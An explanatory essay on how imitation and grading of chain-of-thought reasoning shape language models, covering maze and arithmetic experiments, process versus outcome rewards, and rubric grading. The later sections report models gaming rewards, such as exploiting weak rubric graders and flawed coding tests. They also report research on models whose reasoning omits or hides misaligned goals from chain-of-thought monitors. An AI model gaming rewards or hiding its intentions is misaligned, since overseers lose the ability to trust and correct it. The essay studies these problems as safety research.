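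The formula does not depend on whether a step is true. If the trace contains "7 × 8 = 54", the model gets the lowest penalty by predicting 54. Developers therefore usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer. They train models to imitate the rest, sometimes as preparation for reinforcement learning, according to *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026).

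Owen could copy his one example line by line, but a model in training has to predict thousands of different traces, and the surest way to predict the token after "17 × 45 =" is to multiply. So imitation can teach a real method if the examples are correct and too varied to memorise. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical case, a model learning from step-by-step records of gradient descent, which is a standard way to improve an estimate. The model recovers the method exactly, makes bounded errors, or makes errors that grow as it reasons for longer, depending on the context length and the total amount of working in training.

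### Mazes with the wrong working

Researchers can test whether the meaning of the steps matters by training a model on steps unrelated to the question. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics* with maze models like the one described earlier, which write a log of the A* search algorithm and then a path. One model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct logs. Another trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but with the logs swapped between mazes. A third trained without logs. The researchers repeated the comparison of correct and swapped logs on a second style of maze.

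| Training mazes | Test mazes | No log | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same style | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same style | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were solving, but they could still solve it, like a student who writes out the working for question 4 and then gives the right answer to question 7. On this task, at least, the steps didn't have to be valid reasoning about the problem to help the model solve it.

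It isn't clear why irrelevant logs helped. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped logs rose, so they suspect that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. Writing extra tokens also gives a model more computation before it answers, which may have helped. Or the model may have learned to ignore its log, so mistakes in the log couldn't mislead it. This would help most on unfamiliar mazes.

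### School arithmetic gives a different result

A follow-up involving some of the same researchers suggests that the maze result does not generalize. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems whose steps a program can check. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more.

| Working in the training data | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 20 operations |
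|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% |

Here swapped working was slightly worse than no working. On the longer problems, the model with swapped working scored barely higher than a program that always answers zero, which gets about 15%. So the meaning of the steps did matter once the problems were longer than those the model had practised on. This kind of arithmetic may depend on written steps more than the mazes do, because each quantity is used to calculate the next.

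Even so, the steps didn't all have to be readable. Scrambling the opening sentences kept their names and numbers but put them in an order no person could follow, and a small amount of scrambling did no harm. As problems required more operations, the model trained only on correct working also gave invalid working for a larger share of its correct answers, rising from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. About half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantity somewhere, such as one that happened to equal the right one.

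Puduppully and colleagues also kept the text of a problem and changed the question, much as we changed Owen's rectangle. The model sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question needed. They take this as a sign that it had earlier avoided unnecessary calculations because of its training data, not because it planned. But it made these leftover calculations in only 3.7% of its correct solutions to the 20-operation problems, and in 9.6% when the text contained more irrelevant sentences. It usually adapted to the new question, which Owen couldn't do.

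### Damaging the content or the order of the steps

The maze and arithmetic models learned everything from their training examples. Large language models already know a lot of mathematics before fine-tuning, so traces may teach them something else. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 traces each. They corrupted the content of the steps in some copies' traces and the order of the steps in others'.

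| Training traces | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

The paper reports an average of 56.7% for the original model, but that model's four scores average 54.2%. Two of the tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. The larger gaps support the conclusion that wrong content hurts models' performance much less than broken structure does.

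The paper's title goes too far in saying that "structure, not content, is what matters". If 70% of digits are random, the true digit still appears about 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so the true digit remains the best prediction. When every digit is random, the model can learn only that digits are noise, and its score collapses. "Structure" here also includes whether each step follows from the one before, which most mathematicians would count as part of an argument's meaning. A student mimicking an example neglects this connection when he takes his next line from the example instead of from his own previous line.

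Models trained on broken sequences of steps picked up the mannerisms of reasoning. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though it had nothing to reconsider yet.

Yu and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that training on wrong answers does little harm. Models they trained only on traces with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from about 13% to 34.6% on the same problems it had seen solved wrongly. Memorising those traces would have led it to repeat the mistakes, so it seems to have picked up general habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, and combined them with what it already knew. This doesn't mean that models learn equally well from nonsense, because a long trace with a wrong answer can still be mostly right.

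### How old is the captain?

The captain's age problem tests whether students follow a routine without thinking about the question. Pupils read that a ship is carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then have to work out the captain's age. In the original 1980 study, 78% of first- and second-graders calculated an answer, such as 36. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, point out that these pupils may have known the answer was silly. Schoenfeld calls this the suspension of sense-making. Pupils learn that school problems needn't make sense and that the teacher wants a number, which is another example of the didactic contract.

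Strohmaier and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, five times each. The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 ordinary problems every time, but it also calculated an answer to 29% of the nonsensical ones without comment. The models usually declined to solve the captain problem and similar ones, but had more trouble when the nonsense was subtle. GPT-4.1 calculated that a girl had −3 peaches, described this as unusual, and continued. On classic trick problems from education research, acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 to 80% for GPT-5.

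Declining to answer the captain problem isn't strong evidence of understanding, because the problem is well known and models may have read about it. The failures aren't strong evidence against understanding either, because the prompt described the task as solving a mathematical word problem, which sets up much the same expectation as a classroom does. Test sets can reinforce that expectation. Nine of the 100 problems the researchers drew from SVAMP, a popular collection, were nonsensical, and a grader using a numerical answer key would mark a refusal wrong.

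Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models don't make sense of word problems, partly because they generate text from token probabilities. That argument is weak, since the way a model produces its output doesn't show what it computes beforehand. Results also depend heavily on training. *AbstentionBench*, a test of 20 models, found that reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining unanswerable questions.

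Going along with nonsense seems to be at least partly a habit that other training can change. Until the second half of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time on one benchmark, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's models then began to object more than 70% of the time. Arena reports that Anthropic's 4.5 and 4.6 models also did far better than all others on a newer version, with 100 nonsense questions from fields such as medicine and finance. But in May 2026, *Soohak* (2026) still listed persuasive but incorrect solutions to ill-posed questions as a common failure in difficult mathematics.

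### Problems that look familiar

Reasoning models can also copy from a worked example in the prompt. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that was given an example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 between two four-digit numbers, followed by a question about using those digits to make a number divisible by 22. The example divided the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18. The model copied this idea and stated that the digits in odd and even positions must each sum to 18. This is true if the number uses each digit once, but it follows from the rule for divisibility by 11, which the model had skipped.

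*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 30 familiar riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

| | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
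| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If a model could complete a riddle almost word for word from its opening, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the models were retrieving answers. But they had to answer without extended reasoning and explain their answers in one sentence, so the result may not hold for models that have time to reason. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided giving the original answer to the altered riddles.

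### Defining a concept and misusing it

Students can learn definitions by heart too, and examiners usually assume that someone who defines a concept correctly can also use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested this assumption in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), using seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, or edit a text to fit it, they failed 40% of the time. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong (the paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is chance). GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

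Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people don't recite a definition and then misuse it, so exams designed for people can't establish that a model understands. But they didn't test people on the same tasks, and Vinner and Skemp would probably expect many students to fail in this way.

The models are also old by now. *SenseMath* (2026) found a similar gap in arithmetic, where models could often use a number shortcut when told to but were poor at judging when one applied. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a small study from July 2026, asked models to work with invented physical laws. The newest model it tested, GPT-5.5, did better, passing every test of content in all five trials, but in three of them it failed to organise its rules properly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more mistakes about the content, but five trials per model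 are too few to rank them.

### Proofs that nobody had written

The maze experiment shows that a model can produce convincing steps unrelated to the problem. The claim that models only imitate is much stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with models producing new mathematics.

For example, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in May 2026. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. When Quanta Magazine asked whether proof-checking software had helped the model, Bubeck suggested that it hadn't, since people don't use such software when they reason.

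Owen could not have done this, because there was no worked example to copy. The proof may well combine known techniques, as most human proofs do. But someone who chooses steps only because they resemble earlier ones will soon write a line that doesn't follow, and mathematicians checking the proof will notice.

Kambhampati's account of reasoning models allows for such results. He thinks a model can learn what reasoning steps look like from enough examples to assemble a plausible result, which other software can then verify, Quanta Magazine reports. That may describe part of how models find proofs. Even so, a process that reliably finds valid arguments for unsolved problems does much more than a student who copies line by line. Reinforcement learning is one explanation for how models go beyond their examples, since it rewards any attempt that works, even if it uses a method that appeared in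 no trace.

A model that proves a new theorem may still answer a familiar riddle from memory, just as students who understand a formula often apply it without thinking. So neither the captain problem nor the new proof shows whether a model imitated on some other task. The finished proof also doesn't show how the model found it.

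## What happens when a model's reasoning is graded

A developer who wants valid reasoning as well as right answers can grade a model's steps, as teachers do with students. Developers have tried this with human graders, models trained to grade, and rubrics, mostly to check whether the steps are correct. Some have also graded chains of thought by accident, by letting a grader see text they had meant to hide from it.

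### Five lines with two errors

A cinema sells 40 tickets at £9 and 25 at £6, then pays 20% of its takings to the film's distributor. How much does it keep? The solution below reaches the correct answer, £408. Both the solution and its probabilities, shown as if from a marker trained to judge steps, are invented.

| Line | Correct by itself? | Everything correct so far? | Marker's probability that the line is correct |
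|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 9 = 360 | Yes | Yes | 0.98 |
| 25 × 6 = 160 | No | No | 0.05 |
| 360 + 160 = 510 | No | No | 0.10 |
| 20% of 510 = 102 | Yes | No | 0.95 |
| 510 − 102 = 408 | Yes | No | 0.95 |

The second line is 10 too high and the third is 10 too low, so the errors cancel. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks. A process reward that multiplies the probabilities gives it about 0.004, whereas five lines at 0.98 each would score about 0.90.

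The outcome reward therefore also reinforces "25 × 6 = 160". Over many problems, though, it discourages most bad arithmetic, because a model that writes this line usually gets the wrong total. The errors most likely to remain after training are those that rarely change the answer.

The developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. If the reward is their sum, a model can raise it by adding lines such as 510 = 510. Multiplying the scores removes that incentive but penalises length, since 50 lines scoring 0.98 each give a reward of only 0.36. Lightman and colleagues had a similar problem with padding when they began collecting labels. They built solutions one step at a time, continuing from any step a labeller had accepted, and some solutions got stuck in endless runs of reasonable steps that made little progress.

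### Early results on marking steps

DeepMind researchers made the first thorough comparison of the two rewards in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems in several ways. Each version wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose one, by majority vote on the answer or with a model trained to mark solutions. For each version, people checked the steps of 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

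| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward for right answers | Marker trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Marker trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a marker trained on answers | The same marker | 12.7% | 3.4% |
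| Imitation, then rewards from a marker trained on steps | The same marker | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training the model to imitate human working, but more of those right answers had a mistake in the reasoning. The rates are uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. With answer-only rewards, 19.8% of right answers had faulty reasoning, but that figure would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

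The last two rows are surprising because once the model had imitated human solutions, it hardly mattered whether its marker had learned from answers or from steps. Uesato and colleagues found that markers trained only to predict whether the final answer was right agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with whether the answers were right. Checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict whether an answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect by rewarding a marker for judging outcomes correctly, which also improves its judgements of individual steps.

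In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and many more step labels than DeepMind had. Their marker, trained on step labels, chose from up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and its choices had the right answer for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On 234 newer questions from school and competition exams, a step marker's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a marker trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. They suggest that DeepMind saw little difference in final answers because it had far fewer step labels. But they scored the chosen solutions only by their answers, so the results show that step labels help a marker find right answers, not how a model would write if the marker were training it.

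Both teams also regarded step marking as a safety measure. Lightman and colleagues called it "inherently safer" because it rewards a chain of thought that people endorse, while a model rewarded for outcomes might learn to exploit the reward. One of those colleagues, Bowen Baker, later co-wrote OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* and its 2026 report on chains of thought that the company had accidentally graded.

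### DeepSeek's two approaches

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps early in the development of R1 but gave this up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge, DeepSeek said, "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires the developer to keep retraining that model.

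The first two difficulties don't show up in the cinema problem because each line is a separate sum. A chain of thought about a programming bug might include a guess, a reason to doubt it and a return to an earlier idea. The guess may be wrong and still be useful, so penalising every false statement would discourage exploration.

*DeepSeek-R1* adds that when the grader is itself a model, it becomes easier to exploit as training continues. DeepSeek therefore limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of rounds for tasks such as writing, which it had no reliable rules for scoring, compared with 10,400 rounds for R1-Zero.

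Later in 2025, DeepSeek returned to marking reasoning with a different design. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and a marker that scores each whole proof. A complete and rigorous proof, with every step clearly justified, gets 1. A sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0.

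Experts scored a sample of proofs, and the marker learned to match their scores. Its own reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. Because this reward depended only on the score, the marker could be right for the wrong reason, like the models it was supposed to improve on. For example, if a proof deserves 0.5 because of a gap in its sixth line, a marker that gives 0.5 after reporting a nonexistent error in the third line still gets full reward.

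Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second marker to check whether the faults reported by the first were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first marker's reward by the second's rating, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the first marker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second marker also produced those quality ratings.

The proof-writing model also has to assess its own work. At first, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate marker easily found flaws. DeepSeek based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, so an honest assessment increases the model's reward.

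| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Gives itself 1, with an accurate report | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Minor gap | Gives itself 0.5 and identifies the gap | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Minor gap | Gives itself 1 | At most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Gives itself 0 and identifies the flaw | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Gives itself 1 | 0 |

Human experts then marked the finished system's work. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Marking reasoning can evidently improve it, at least when the marker's justifications for its marks are also checked. However, DeepSeek marked the model's submitted proofs, which are supposed to be tidy, so the results don't show how the same marking would affect a chain of thought.

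### Rubrics and the models trained on them

Questions about medicine or science often have no short answer that a program can check. Developers increasingly write a rubric for each question, assign a weight to each criterion, and have a language model decide which criteria a response meets. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first two, it scores 0.8.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a much better one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger models whether the model deserved credit for the criteria it had just begun to earn credit on.

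| Marker used in training | Subject | New credit that all three stronger models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21% throughout |
| Strong | Science | 19–28% throughout |

The model's marks from the weak marker kept rising long after its marks from the stronger models had stopped improving. The pattern was the same for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

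The unearned credit fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes the marker gave credit when the response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Sometimes it accepted a different point on the same topic as the one the criterion described. Sometimes it credited a claim that wasn't in the response, much as physics assistants credited a terse script with principles the student hadn't stated. The strong marker made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but they were divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

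Using a better marker doesn't fix gaps in the rubric. After training with the strong marker, judges using a rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

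The weights suggest why. About 90% of the marks were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations, and they trained only one model for each setting. The judges were also language models with their own biases, but a bias against long answers wouldn't fully explain the drop in factual correctness.

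Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a weakness in the grader to watch models find it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they gave a small model a bonus whenever its answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following task, it took 116 training steps to exploit the favoured words, 301 for the layout and 478 for the self-praise. Features that already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones tended to spread sooner, because the ordinary reward also reinforced them.

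The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. On a test of health questions, the original model scored 42.8. Training with an unaltered marker raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. A bonus worth half the marks is unrealistically large, but real markers have such preferences. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists padding among the usual exploits, where a model writes long answers with little substance to satisfy a criterion about completeness.

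Developers have several partial remedies. They can drop some criteria at random in each round, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to give the same answers without it. In training with the weak marker, this likelihood stopped rising at about the time that scores from the stronger models stopped improving, while scores from the weak marker kept rising.

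### What a proof checker can and can't check

All these markers predict whether text deserves marks, and its wording can influence the prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts them with programs that test each step against a fixed rule, so the step is "checked rather than predicted".

A formal proof checker such as Lean is the strictest marker of this kind. The model must write its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts a line only if it follows by a stated rule from definitions, axioms or earlier lines. A confident tone or the word "clearly" makes no difference. The checker would reject the cinema solution at 25 × 6 = 160, even though the final answer is right. A model can still find a proof without any insight by trying thousands of variations, but the proof will be valid if the checker works properly.

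A valid proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement anyone wanted. Suppose a person translating a problem accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. Any conclusion follows from this contradiction, so the checker will accept a proof of whatever the problem asks for. If the model translates the problem itself and is rewarded for proving the result, training can favour translations that make the proof easy. The developer also has to stop the model from adding the desired conclusion as an extra axiom.

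A proof checker doesn't test whether a proof explains anything to a reader. It also ignores the chain of thought that came before the proof, which might describe a different method or none at all. Most of what people ask of models, such as medical advice, has no formal statement to prove. Some researchers therefore use formal tools to label steps and then train an ordinary marker on the labels. This saves human effort, but the resulting marker is again predicting whether a step is correct, not proving it.

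### Chains of thought graded by accident

Grading a chain of thought heavily on how it looks can lead a model to leave its intentions out of the text while still acting on them, so many developers try not to grade the chain of thought.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that language models scored transcripts of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and some of these graders could see the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training.

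For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored 1.5% of the attempts. The reviewer, who had seen a draft of OpenAI's report, found it unclear whether this was 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or only of the part where the error occurred.

OpenAI looked for damage by comparing the scores markers gave with and without access to the chain of thought, and found no easily measurable difference. Its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can tell bad behaviour from good, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also deliberately graded chains of thought in experiments. All but one of these put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model, and they left the properties OpenAI examined largely unchanged.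 OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability.

### What OpenAI's tests could miss

The reviewer mostly agrees, estimating that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised. The remaining doubt is about rare statements, which may not show up in average scores.

Out of a million attempts, the markers would see the chain of thought in 15,000. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, or 15 attempts, the model writes that it wants power for itself, and that the markers give a lower score only in those 15. During training, the model might learn to stop mentioning this goal. Nothing else in the chain of thought would need to change, so the monitorability score would stay the same.

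The comparison of marks couldn't rule this out either. Two markers without access to the chain of thought might disagree on 3% of attempts just because their prompts differ slightly, so an extra 1% caused by access to the text would be hard to notice.

Whether fifteen attempts in a million are harmless depends on the total number of attempts. OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret. The reviewer thinks the total may be so large that even this fraction exceeds the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI's own experiments address the problem of scale, but for other properties of the text, such as how confident it sounds. A model might learn to drop a rare and damaging admission much faster or much more slowly than it learns to sound confident.

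Redwood Research estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident made these models hide misaligned goals or other worrying thoughts. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch a model planning a harmful action, because the model would need to reason about the action. The main loss would be evidence of such goals, which researchers might never discover.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. Its staff told the reviewer that the rare-admissions scenario was unlikely but couldn't share the reason. They added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. The reviewer finds the report very reasonable if the missing details are favourable, but not at all convincing if OpenAI chose what to reveal to make itself look good.

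### Anthropic's larger error

Anthropic had already made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research, the error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in Claude Mythos Preview's training also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate problem with Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

Redwood's article on these errors praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding them. OpenAI later disclosed its own, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make and hard to see from outside the company. Redwood guesses that many teams at Anthropic build training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

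The larger error should have been easy to catch. If 8% of samples expose the chain of thought, an audit of 100 random samples has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of missing them all. But an audit of that size would have at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To find that one, developers could use an automated test that Redwood suggests, which changes only the chain of thought in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

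We can't tell from the figures of 8% and 1.5% which company's models were affected more, because the effect also depends on how much weight the graders gave to the chain of thought and what they rewarded in it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to the accidents. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its chain of thought and its answer, so training on one shapes the other.

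### Pressure from rewards for the answer

If Greenblatt is right, a developer can shape a model's chain of thought without grading it. A habit the model learns for its answers, such as never mentioning a forbidden topic, may also appear in its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites work by Drori and colleagues (2025) on this spillover.

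Spillover could also occur because the model reads its own chain of thought before writing its answer, so harmless-sounding reasoning may make a harmless-sounding answer more likely. When the marker, which sees only the answer, rewards a harmless-sounding one, training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The effect is similar to rewarding the chain of thought for sounding harmless.

The reviewer of OpenAI's accident thinks spillover may well matter more than the accident did, and so may the common practice of training a new model on text from an older one, which passes on any habits of concealment the older one had. The reviewer therefore advises campaigners and company staff not to focus too heavily on keeping graders away from the chain of thought, since that may not be enough to keep it monitorable.

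Even a routine part of the training formula might make a model's chain of thought less faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute told models about flaws in a set of coding tasks and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. In one run, which included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's choice of words, the model's chain of thought didn't match what it did, while in a run without the penalty it was faithful. The original model would rarely have written about breaking the rules, so the penalty may have discouraged the model from writing such sentences. But this result compares two runs, and Golechha and colleagues present it as preliminary.

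### When the reward contradicts the task

Yan and Hewitt tested the effect of rewarding the wrong thing alone. They trained three open models on two versions of each task, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a reward that contradicted them. They never scored the chain of thought or trained the models to make their answers look good.

| Instructions | What the wrong reward favoured | Answers that broke the instructions after training on the wrong reward | The same after training on the correct reward |
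|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0% |
| Score two equally good responses fairly | Preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% | 0% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% | 11–15% |

A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the instructions and the chain of thought, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing some other goal. On average, it flagged only 18% of the cases where the answer broke the instructions. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In some of the coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to a phrase such as "Output code".

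This is performative reasoning that no grader required. The models' reasoning was mostly about whatever the prompt mentioned, and the prompt never mentioned the real reward. The answer could score well without the reasoning stating the real goal, so training put no pressure on the models to state it.

The result didn't require a contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but still rewarded long answers, the chains of thought were slightly less informative on average. One model was an exception, because it listed so many topics to cover that the monitor could predict a long answer.

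These conditions are harsher than ordinary training, in which most rewards are roughly right and a few have exploitable flaws. The monitor was also unusually handicapped because it couldn't see the answers, and anyone who could see them could have counted the words. But developers can't always detect a flawed reward from the answer, and they can't realistically check every reward in a large collection of training tasks. Leaving the chain of thought ungraded would not have protected it here.

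Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward is. After a first training run, they show another language model some of the attempts with their scores and ask it to describe what the reward favours. They collect eight descriptions and keep the one that most raises the score of a model that hasn't been trained on the task. They then repeat the training with this description added to the prompt for half the attempts, but update the model as if the description had not been there, so that it learns to state the goal without being told it.

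The share of rule-breaking answers that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The models still broke the instructions most of the time, but they now wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution". On the coding task, these words seemed to affect the answer. An untrained model broke the instructions 28 percentage points more often when it continued from the new chains of thought than when it continued from the old ones. On the word-limit task, the old and new chains of thought had almost the same effect, so the old ones had also been steering the answer towards excessive length, though nothing in them stated this.

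The method requires a second round of training and causes false alarms. For models trained to judge fairly, the reward favoured a result close to a tie "regardless of response quality", according to the inferred description. That was accurate, since people had rated the paired responses equally, but the monitor flagged it as a sign of cheating.

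## Which findings about students carry over to training AI, and which do not

Developers who graded models' reasoning ran into several problems that teachers already had, such as markers giving credit for things that weren't on the page. But similar problems can have different causes in students and models, and then a classroom remedy may fail on a model. Writing out the argument that links marks to performative working makes it easier to compare the causes.

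### The argument in four premises

1. The marker sees only the text.
2. The reward depends on the text.
3. The learner changes towards whatever earns the reward.
4. Text that earns the reward costs less to produce than the understanding it should show.

If all four are true, grading students' working makes it weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose 60 of 100 students understand percentages. When nobody marks explanations, 54 of those 60 write one, and so do 4 of the other 40, so a teacher who sees an explanation can be 93% sure that its writer understands. Once the teacher gives marks for explanations, 57 of the 60 write one, but so do 24 of the others, who have learned what an explanation looks like. The teacher can then be only 70% sure.

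Marking may also have helped some students understand percentages. If 75 of the 100 now understood them, and students in each group wrote explanations at the same rates as before, the figure would be about 83%. The class would know more, but an explanation would still be weaker evidence of understanding than when nobody marked it. The argument is about what a marker can infer, so teachers can accept it and still have good reasons to mark working.

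Developers have a stricter requirement than teachers do, because a model may fully understand a problem and still misreport how it solved it, as Marta did with her rectangle.

### What markers can see besides the text

An examiner who has never met the student sees only the written answers. A teacher can also ask questions, which is how Erlwanger discovered Benny's false rules, and can compare a page with months of other things the student has said and done. This helps less than we might hope, since Ms Duo knew her class and still thought nearly all of them were working as she intended.

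Developers can question a model about its reasoning, as a teacher can question a student, but its reply is more text of the kind they are trying to check. They also have methods that teachers lack. They can run a model on the same question a thousand times, each time as if it were new, whereas a student who tries a question again has already seen it. They can also cut the model's reasoning short, change a line of it, or train a probe on its activations.

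The first premise is therefore weaker for models where probes work. Boppana and colleagues' probe often predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer to a recall question long before a reader of the text could. But they trained it to pick one of four letters, not to recognise understanding, so it would catch Marta but miss Owen. If a developer rewarded a model based on a probe's readings, the same argument might also apply to activations instead of text.

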